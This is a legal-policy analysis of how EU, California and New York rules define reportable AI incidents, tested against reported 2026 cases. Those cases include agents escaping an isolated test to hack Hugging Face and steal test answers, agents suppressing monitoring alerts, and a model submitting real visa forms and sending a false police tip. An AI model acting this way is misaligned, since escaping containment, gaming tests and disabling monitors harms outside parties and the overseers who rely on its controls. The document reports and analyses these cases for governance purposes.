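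The first row follows from Article 73(10), which limits reports about high-risk medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights. EU medical device law has its own reporting system for injuries. So the Commission's first example of indirect causation, a misread medical image, would often fall outside Article 73, even though the guidance is meant to explain that article.

Article 55 has no such exemption. The frontier developer may therefore be the only company that has to tell an AI regulator about the injury, although it is the furthest from the patient and the least likely to find out. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* agree to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and social media, and to make it easier for other companies and users to report to them. But if the hospital tells only the software company, and the software company tells nobody,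 the frontier developer's 15-day reporting period does not start.

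## How US states narrowed the reportable incident, 2024 to 2026

California's first proposed definition of a reportable AI incident covered many events that harmed nobody, which Europe's definition excludes. For example, a developer might have had to report the theft of a model's weights before anyone had used them. Legislators had removed most of these events from the definition by the time California enacted a law in September 2025. New York later made a similar change but kept a shorter reporting deadline.

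### SB 1047's "AI safety incident"

As of April 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to a new Frontier Model Division within 72 hours, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The division would have published anonymised reports. Incidents included a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that a model carried out on its own and no user had requested. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have to guess whether to report.

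The Legislature had dropped that word by the time it passed the bill in August. In the final text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), an incident had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through one of four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own in a way that no user requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
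- a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause a critical harm or materially enable one.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from certain crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight.

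Without the condition about risk, the first kind of event would have included much of what AI agents do. For example, an agent asked to book a flight may check the user's calendar without being told to. The condition excluded such cases, but it was vague too, and CalChamber's complaint about "unsafe" applies almost as well to "demonstrably increases". If a thief copies a model's weights but doesn't have the computers to run the model, he could still sell the copy to someone who does. The risk has arguably increased, but the developer would struggle to demonstrate it.

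The bill also let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a developer only if the developer's violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A company that hid a harmless theft would have broken the law, but a court might only have ordered it to comply.

### What changed between July and September 2025

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, put a new definition into SB 53. The text of 8 July 2025, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month, listed four kinds of "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to a model's weights counted even if it injured nobody. Loss of control counted if it caused any property damage, and a model deceiving its developer counted even if this did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

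Wiener then agreed to several changes with the committee, some of which widened the definition. One lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries required for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50, though the committee's explanation of the changes gives no reason for this. Another added a fifth kind of incident, in which a model first reached one of its developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk.

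By September the fifth kind was gone, and three of the other four were narrower. The table applies each version to seven invented events. "Depends" means the developer had to report the event only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

| Event | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, 8 July | SB 53 with the committee's July changes | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider copies a model's weights but injures nobody | Depends | Yes | Yes | No |
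| Agent escapes control and destroys $300m of data | Depends | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent escapes control and breaks a worker's arm | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, with no clear rise in catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model reaches its developer's threshold for help with biological weapons | No | No | Yes | No |
| Terrorists kill 70 people with a chemical weapon made with a model's expert help | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
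| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack on hospitals that kills 70 patients | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |

In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee did not say who asked for that change.

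Industry letters from July suggest some of the reasons. CalChamber and other trade groups wanted the Legislature to "eliminate vague triggers", according to the committee. They also objected to counting a model's assistance in a cyberattack, since existing software can assist in one too. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, warned that companies could be investigated over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". That is the closest either letter comes to arguing for a realised-harm test.

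Vagueness is a poor reason for the change to the clause on weights, because a developer can check its logs for unauthorised access more easily than it can find out whether a thief later injured someone. A better argument is that the July clause covered too much. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases a year in which employees open weight files without permission, and one in which an outsider copies them. The July text would have required 41 reports, while the enacted text requires none unless someone is injured. A clause limited to copying by outsiders would have required one.

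The change also fits badly with the Legislature's stated purpose. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators call timely reports essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen frontier model is an emerging risk, but SB 53 doesn't require its developer to report the theft until it leads to an injury.

Other parts of the law partly fill this gap. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Employees who work on such risks can tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" before anyone suffers harm. But neither provision requires a company to report a particular theft.

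### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under the clause on weights, any bodily injury counts, even a broken finger, but it is harder to establish that the theft "results in" the injury. Suppose a thief copies a model in January and sells it, and in November the buyer uses it to disable a clinic's equipment, which injures a patient. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only in November, and the developer has to find out that its model was involved. If the buyer instead uses the model to steal $800 million from banks, this clause never applies.

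Another clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which can be read in two ways. Suppose a nerve agent made with a model's help could have killed 1,000 people but killed three. Arguably, a risk of more than 50 deaths has not materialised. But the three deaths resulted from a risk of that size, so a court could also decide that the clause covers them. The first reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "materialization", but the second fits the law's purpose better.

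A catastrophic risk also has to be "foreseeable". If a model kills 200 people in a way nobody could have foreseen, the developer could argue that this clause doesn't apply. The developer would still have to report the deaths if they resulted from a loss of control.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" or specify whose control matters. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of the "developer or user", but the clause on loss of control mentions neither. Suppose a warehouse's AI agent ignores the warehouse's stop command and breaks a worker's arm, but the developer could have shut it down remotely. This case is borderline because the user lost control but the developer arguably didn't.

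The July version of this clause had no minimum amount of damage, so an agent that escaped control and deleted a $20 file would have counted. The Legislature could have excluded such cases by setting a minimum of, say, $1 million. Instead, it removed property damage from the clause, which now also excludes the $300 million loss in the table.

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. Instead, the developer has to make three judgements, beginning with whether the model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert its controls or monitoring. An agent that reports passing a safety check it failed may have deceived its developer or made a mistake. The clause doesn't cover an agent that openly switches off a monitor, because it hasn't deceived anyone, or one that deceives only a customer, because the deception must be against the developer.

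The developer then has to decide whether the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If the agent hid its use of a forbidden shortcut during a coding test, the exception doesn't seem to apply, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. It is less clear whether the exception covers a general safety test that looks for many kinds of bad behaviour.

Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition added after July. Suppose the developer's safety team put the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 1 in 10,000 before the deception and 2 in 10,000 afterwards. The estimate has doubled, but it has risen by only 0.01 percentage points. The model may also have been just as dangerous before the deception, which only revealed the risk to the team. Whether that risk has "increased" depends on whether it is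 compared with the earlier danger or the earlier estimate.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 1047 used the phrase "mass casualties" without defining it. SB 53 replaced it with the 50-person threshold and doubled the threshold for damage, from $500 million to $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. But an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage falls below both thresholds. The statute doesn't define "serious injury", so it can be unclear how many people count toward the threshold.

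The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

In July, the bill had covered any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The human oversight condition explains the last row of the table. If criminals choose the hospitals and approve each step of the attack, they are supervising the model, so the 70 deaths probably don't come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The case would be borderline if one criminal were watching 500 agents at once and could read only a few of their messages.

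SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk, according to the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces: lawful activity of the federal government; harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not "materially contribute" to it; and information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

This last exclusion fits the advice of Newsom's expert group, which recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines create. The exclusion's wording leaves room for dispute. Suppose a model combines publicly available facts from 12 chemistry papers into a working procedure for making a poison, and nobody has published that procedure. In its September analysis, the committee contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information, with a frontier model, which can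 synthesise it. That contrast suggests the exclusion shouldn't apply to the procedure.

SB 53's wording also closes a gap in SB 1047. The earlier bill excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model", so a smaller AI model that the bill didn't cover could have counted as a public source. Under SB 53, no foundation model counts as a public source, whatever its size.

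The committee also describes a rule that a fall in equity value is not damage to or loss of property. If an agent destroys $700 million of a bank's records and the bank's shares then lose $4 billion in value, only the $700 million counts.

### One theft of $1.2 billion or 400 smaller ones

The 50-person and $1 billion thresholds apply to harm "arising from a single incident". The July version of the bill used the phrase "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and CalChamber's coalition complained that this was contradictory and greatly expanded the bill's scope. The Legislature removed "scheme" and "course of conduct" but didn't add a rule for deciding what counts as one incident. SB 1047 had explicitly covered a "series of cyberattacks".

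Suppose 400 companies send their bills using agents based on the same frontier model. The developer introduces the same flaw in two updates, one for 250 of the companies and one for the other 150. The flaw makes the agents invent charges, and nobody checks them. Over six weeks, each company's customers lose $3 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. Assume that a human who did this would be guilty of theft by false pretense, which SB 53 covers.

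| What counts as one incident | Number of incidents | Largest loss | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thefts caused by the flaw | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| All thefts caused by one update | 2 | $750 million | No |
| All thefts by one company's agent | 400 | $3 million | No |

The developer has to report the thefts as a catastrophic risk that has materialised only if they count as one incident, rather than two or 400. The other clauses probably don't require a report, because the thefts injured nobody and the agents didn't deceive their developer.

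Under the July wording, the losses would have been harder to keep separate. The agents took money in the same way for six weeks, which looks like one course of conduct even if nobody planned a scheme. A court could treat the removal of "course of conduct" as evidence that the Legislature wanted a narrower count, but the court would still have to decide whether to count by flaw, update or company.

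Whether injuries count as one incident or many matters less when they are caused by AI agents that are out of control. If such agents injured one patient at each of 60 hospitals, every injury would be reportable under the loss-of-control clause either way.

### What "discover" means in California

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The statute doesn't define that word, and its other provisions support different readings. A report must explain why the event qualifies, which suggests that a developer discovers an incident only once it has decided that the definition applies. But under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer that "discovers information" after filing may amend its report, so the Legislature expected some reports to be incomplete.

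The July text did not include the right to amend. CalChamber's coalition complained then, and again in September, that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovery. The coalition was assuming that discovery comes before the developer has all the facts. That assumption and the Legislature's emphasis on timely reports support the view that a developer discovers an incident when it has good evidence of one, though a court could disagree.

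A developer also has a reason to prefer the later date. The committee describes a penalty of up to $1 million for a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident. It mentions none for smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

California also has a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury. The committee added it in July, partly because New York's bill required reports within 72 hours. A developer that meets this deadline still has to report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

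The narrower definition of an incident leaves some imminent threats outside the 24-hour deadline. Suppose a developer learns that someone has stolen its model and plans to use it tomorrow to shut down a hospital's equipment. The threat to life is imminent, but the theft has not injured anyone yet, so it isn't a critical safety incident and the deadline doesn't apply. The committee gave the example of a developer having to notify law enforcement when it detects that its model has helped to develop a biological weapon. Under the enacted definition, however, that isn't an incident until the weapon has harmed someone, unless the model also deceived its developer.

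### New York's 72 hours

The RAISE Act that New York's Legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "safety incident" much as SB 1047 had. The definition covered known cases of critical harm, as well as events such as theft of model weights, failure of controls or unrequested behaviour by a model, if those events gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Large developers had 72 hours to report an incident.

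Governor Hochul wanted wording closer to California's. Her proposal gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required reports only when one had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators accepted much of California's language but kept the 72-hour deadline, which Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The amended act otherwise follows California's closely, so New York seems to have combined California's narrower definition with a deadline as short as SB 1047's. Illinois SB 315 reportedly also sets a 72-hour deadline.

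Accounts of the December agreement differ on when New York's 72 hours begin. Route Fifty reports that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start them. CIO Dive, citing Hochul's announcement, says they run from learning of an incident. Fisher Phillips and *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) say they run from determining that one has occurred. SB 1047 had specified that its 72 hours ran from learning of the incident or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had happened, whichever came first.

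The date a deadline runs from can matter more than its length. In the warehouse case, suppose the developer hears about the worker's broken arm on 1 June. On 3 June it finds signs in its logs that the model ignored a stop command. Its engineers confirm this on 12 June, and its lawyers conclude on 20 June that the event was a critical safety incident.

| What starts the deadline | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
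|---|---|---|
| Logs point to the model, 3 June | 6 June | 18 June |
| Engineers confirm it, 12 June | 15 June | 27 June |
| Lawyers decide that the event qualifies, 20 June | 23 June | 5 July |

If New York's period begins with the lawyers' decision and California's begins with the logs, the report is due on 18 June in California and 23 June in New York. A company could also postpone a deadline that depends on its lawyers' decision by consulting them later. SB 1047's test limited such delays because the 72 hours could begin as soon as the company had enough evidence, even if its lawyers hadn't reached a conclusion.

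Federal rules could eventually replace both states' reporting systems. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal rule instead if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a similar provision in New York. A federal rule that required reports of stolen weights within 30 days, whether or not the theft injured anyone, would cover more events than California's law but allow twice as much time. The office would have to decide whether such a rule was stricter.

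## The AI agent incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People wanted reporting laws to reveal events like this, but it is doubtful whether any law required OpenAI to report it. Several more incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became public over the next few months, and most are just as hard to fit into the definitions.

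### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models, acting as agents, could attack software. It had authorised attacks only within an isolated environment without internet access. Apparently without instructions from anyone, the agents left that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test tasks instead of solving them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls this the first known cyber incident carried out autonomously by systems that were not yet available to the public.

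The incident harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that other customer-facing models, datasets and packages were unaffected. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited and say no one was physically injured.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In it, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI had for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out of the test environment.

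### Three clauses that require injury or mass harm

California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026, and three of its four kinds of critical safety incident are fairly easy to rule out.

The clause on model weights requires a death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. The agents were also looking for test answers, not weights.

SB 53's clause on loss of control also requires a death or injury. Bonta's complaint describes the attack as a loss of control, which would be hard to dispute because the agents spent roughly two and a half days attacking another company before their developer knew. But the attack doesn't meet the clause if nobody was hurt. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, OpenAI might have had to report the attack if Hugging Face's losses counted as damage to property.

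The remaining clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The attack resembles one item on the statute's list, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On the wider reading, a small harm is enough if it results from a risk of that size. That would still require showing that the agents could foreseeably have caused deaths or losses on that scale in a single incident. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but it was a break-in at one company, and his claim doesn't show that a catastrophe was foreseeable.

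### Could the deception clause apply during a test?

SB 53's clause on deception requires no harm, but it applies only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The attack began during an evaluation, but that probably doesn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, because the exception depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit.

"This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on software. If the exception covered everything that happens during any evaluation, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would have no effect, and courts usually avoid reading a statute that way. So conduct during an evaluation can be a critical safety incident.

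Arnold and Llerena also think that the attack arguably falls outside the exception, partly because the test wasn't designed for an attack on a real company. That fact gives their view limited support, because the clause is about deceiving a developer rather than attacking an outsider. OpenAI could answer by describing the behaviour more broadly, since it wanted to know whether its agents could defeat security measures, and they did. Both descriptions can fit the same act, but the narrower one is closer to the words of the clause.

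The phrase "outside the context" is ambiguous. Suppose a test gives an agent reasons to lie to a simulated supervisor, and the agent gets onto the real internet and sends false reports to the engineers running the test. If "context" means the occasion of the test, the deception is still part of an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the developer needn't report it. If "context" means the controlled setting, the agent has left it and the exception doesn't apply. The second reading seems better, since the exception presumably exists so that developers don't have to report deception they provoked under safe conditions.

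It is less clear whether OpenAI's agents deceived the company at all. They tried to complete the test with stolen answers, and handing in stolen answers misleads the tester about how they were obtained. But the clause requires deception that subverts "controls or monitoring", and a misleading test result fits only if testing a model's abilities counts as monitoring it. Arnold and Llerena also offer the more innocent reading that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. When the two wrote in July, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

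A later disclosure may fit this clause better than the attack does. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this during ordinary work, its developer couldn't rely on the exception for evaluations. Suppressing an alert to hide a problem also looks more like deception than openly switching off a monitor.

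Even then, the developer would have to decide whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking makes an agent's actions potentially more damaging, but so do most improvements in AI, and they think a break-in with limited losses is too far removed from mass injury. The clause also requires the model to use deception "in a manner that" demonstrates the increased risk, so a developer could argue that only the quality of the deception matters, and that a sophisticated attack accompanied by a clumsy lie would not qualify.

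These doubts compound, because the clause applies only if every condition is met. For example, if a lawyer estimates a 60% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that it would reject the evaluation exception, and a 20% chance that it would find a material increase in risk, and the three questions are independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 10%. At those odds, a developer could reasonably decide not to report, although it might reach a different answer after investigating further. Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the proper order, since reports are supposed to produce the information that a developer needs here to decide whether it must report.

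*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's mandatory threshold. Their conclusion fits the text of SB 53 and the facts public at the time. It doesn't bind a court, and it would be weaker if evidence showed that the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI.

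New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the beginning of 2027, so they did not apply in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena say that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A similar attack in 2027 would therefore raise the same questions in all three states, but a developer would have only 72 hours to answer them in New York and Illinois.

### Article 3(49) and the attack

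Europe's definition starts with an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The agents' conduct easily meets this part because the Commission's draft guidance includes unexpected behaviour. Fernández Ashman and colleagues had criticised the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident, and this incident involved hundreds of agents. They could be counted as one system or hundreds, but OpenAI was running all of them, so it would have been responsible for reporting the incident either way.

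The attack must also have led, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- **Death or serious harm to health.** Nobody has reported either.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** A regulator might conceivably treat a large AI hosting platform as critical infrastructure, but there is no sign that the agents disrupted it irreversibly.
- **Infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights.** This would depend on whether the agents gained access to personal data. The Commission's draft would also require interference with rights on a large scale.
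- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Hugging Face could still use its systems. It had to spend time and money on the break-in, but that isn't clearly damage to property.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that many terms in this definition are undefined or vague. This matters little here, because on most readings the known facts fall well short of all four outcomes, so Article 3(49) probably didn't cover the attack by itself.

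The Code of Practice required signatories to report the attack within five days if it was a "serious cybersecurity breach". OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

According to The Indian Express, European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public. If OpenAI first learned of its models' role on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, its five-day deadline fell on 21 July, the day of its own announcement, and a report made before that announcement would have been on time. If OpenAI learned earlier, the deadline was also earlier.

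### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the testing incidents, so the Act did not apply to them.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a different answer. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this view, an agent that got out and then did nothing would still be exempt. It is also unclear what counts as an effect on the EU market, and an attack on a company with a few European customers might or might not qualify.

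Two models were behind the attack, and only one was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The exemption for work before release fits the unreleased model better than the released one. But Bonta's complaint refers to "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI might argue that the version of the released model it tested wasn't the one it sold. A regulator would then have to decide when a modified model is still the same model. The Commission's rule on modifications addresses that question only for companies that modify another company's model.

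It is also unclear whether this was a test in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned an isolated test, but the agents brought a real company into it. The exemption applies if the developer's plan determines what kind of test it was, but if the actual conditions determine that, the exemption ended when the agents reached Hugging Face.

### Three published readings

Between July and November, lawyers and policy analysts published conflicting assessments of the attack. Arnold and Llerena wrote about the US states, and in October Bastians and Herbosch wrote about the EU. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) considered both in *AI Goes Off Script*.

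| | Law considered | Did OpenAI have to report the attack? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena, July | California, New York and Illinois | Arguably not | Whether the attack meets every condition of the deception clause |
| Bastians and Herbosch, October | EU AI Act | Yes | Whether future incidents will be reportable |
| Fischer and Presta, November | US state laws and EU AI Act | Not clearly under the state laws; unclear in the EU | Whether a cyberattack without one of the four outcomes is a serious incident |

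Fischer and Presta cite Bastians and Herbosch when they say that the EU's definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack. This gives an incomplete impression of Bastians and Herbosch's article, whose summary states that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the attack could fall outside the four outcomes in Article 3(49) even though OpenAI had to report it for another reason, such as its commitments under the Code.

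Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that its guidance isn't binding. It would still be awkward for OpenAI to deny that it had to report, since it signed the Code and did report.

### Four other cases

Like the Hugging Face attack, other incidents fell into gaps between the definitions. The table covers four of them, based on public facts and on the assumptions that the developer follows the Code and that the AI Act covers tests that affect outsiders.

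| Case | Known harm | SB 53 | Article 3(49) alone | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access; no reported injury | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable if serious |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during security tests | Unauthorised access; no reported injury | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable if serious |
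| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Unauthorised access; no reported injury | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable if serious |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications on a live US government site | No application processed; no systems compromised | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |

The cases differ in ways that would matter if someone challenged the results, even though the results look alike. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Code's five-day deadline would have ruled out such a wait only for OpenAI's report to the AI Office, so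 the regulator could have received a report on time while the victim still knew nothing. The Commission official's reading of the Act might not cover this case anyway, because it is unclear how a breach of an Australian government portal affects the EU market.

The Medicare case could also come closer to a rights infringement than the others if the agent accessed information about individual patients. A portal that publishes statistics may hold no such information. Even if the agent did access it, clause (c) of Article 3(49) would still require an infringement of EU law, which may not protect Australian patients in these circumstances.

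Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July. Its models were supposed to practise attacks in isolated test environments, but a set-up error left those environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). This makes SB 53's deception clause even harder to apply here than to the Hugging Face attack. A model that uses a connection left open by mistake hasn't necessarily subverted a control, let alone by deception. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. A company that reviewed fewer might have had nothing to disclose.

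In the Gemini case, an outside lab ran the test. SB 53's deception clause covers deception "against the frontier developer", so if Gemini had deceived only the lab, the clause wouldn't apply. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Under both SB 53 and the Code, the developer's deadline depends on its own knowledge, so an outside tester can delay a report by not telling the developer what happened.

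The visa case is the furthest from a conventional cyberattack. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

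The model made 20 false starts on a visa form, which would hardly interest a security agency if a person had done it. The case is notable because the model left a practice setting and acted in a real one without permission. Voluntary federal guidance from October would probably count that as an incident. The definitions in SB 53 and Article 3(49) depend mainly on consequences, and this case had almost none.

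Hoefer also describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. If such a tip had led to a police raid in which someone was hurt, California's 15-day reporting deadline would still have started only when Anthropic discovered the incident. Such a deadline can speed up reporting without making companies look for incidents. If Anthropic had discovered the incident on 25 September, for example, it would have had until 10 October to report it, nearly three months after the tip.

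### Requests for information from the EU

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had sent requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings, so this was an investigation in the ordinary sense of trying to find out what had happened, but not in the legal sense.

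A request for information is a preliminary step. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and other information from a provider of a general-purpose model to check its compliance with the Act. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission can send a simple request or make a formal decision requiring an answer, and that it isn't publicly known which form it used with these two companies.

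The timing of the requests is somewhat unclear. The AI Office sent its first ones on 29 August but didn't name the recipients. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. Five days later, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in a speech that requests had gone out on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she didn't name the companies. Constantin writes, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

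In the most recent account, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. Unnamed sources said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings before the end of the year, though the decision could slip to January. They also said that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, which fits the official's view that the Act applies once a test affects the EU market.

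The AI Office can pursue either company without settling what "serious incident" means. Its questions are about security and monitoring, and Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce those models' risks. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could therefore be right that an attack wasn't reportable and still be fined for failing to prevent it, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So far the Commission has found no infringement.

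The companies could also argue that the AI Office can't punish what happened before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. That argument would be weaker for poor security or monitoring that continued afterwards.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

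The California Attorney General's complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, and does not name SB 53 on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part, a plaintiff can rely on a breach of another statute, which might in theory be SB 53. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the case as about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, and a claim that OpenAI illegally failed to report would contradict what California officials had said about the threshold.

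These older laws suit Bonta's case better because he doesn't have to show death, injury or $1 billion in damage. He argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance because it puts the public at risk, and that OpenAI misled people about how safely it ran its tests. He could also win more than under SB 53, which sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report an incident. He wants a court order that changes how OpenAI works and makes it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

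Federal hacking law would probably have helped less. Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an agent acts without instructions, it is hard to identify a person who had that intention.

Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 known incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, his office refers both to "at least 80 cyber incidents" and to OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. These counts could differ, because one loss of control could lead to break-ins at three companies or at none. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident in Bonta's total, although hundreds of agents took part. The exact number may not matter much to a nuisance claim, for which a pattern of danger could be enough. Under SB 53, OpenAI would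 have to assess each incident separately, and each one that qualified would have its own deadline.

Without the agents' logs, which only OpenAI has, Bonta can't easily check whether any of the 80 incidents involved the kind of deception that SB 53 covers. His office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. In the complaint, as The Vanguard USA quotes it from CyberScoop, he describes the company's response to his subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

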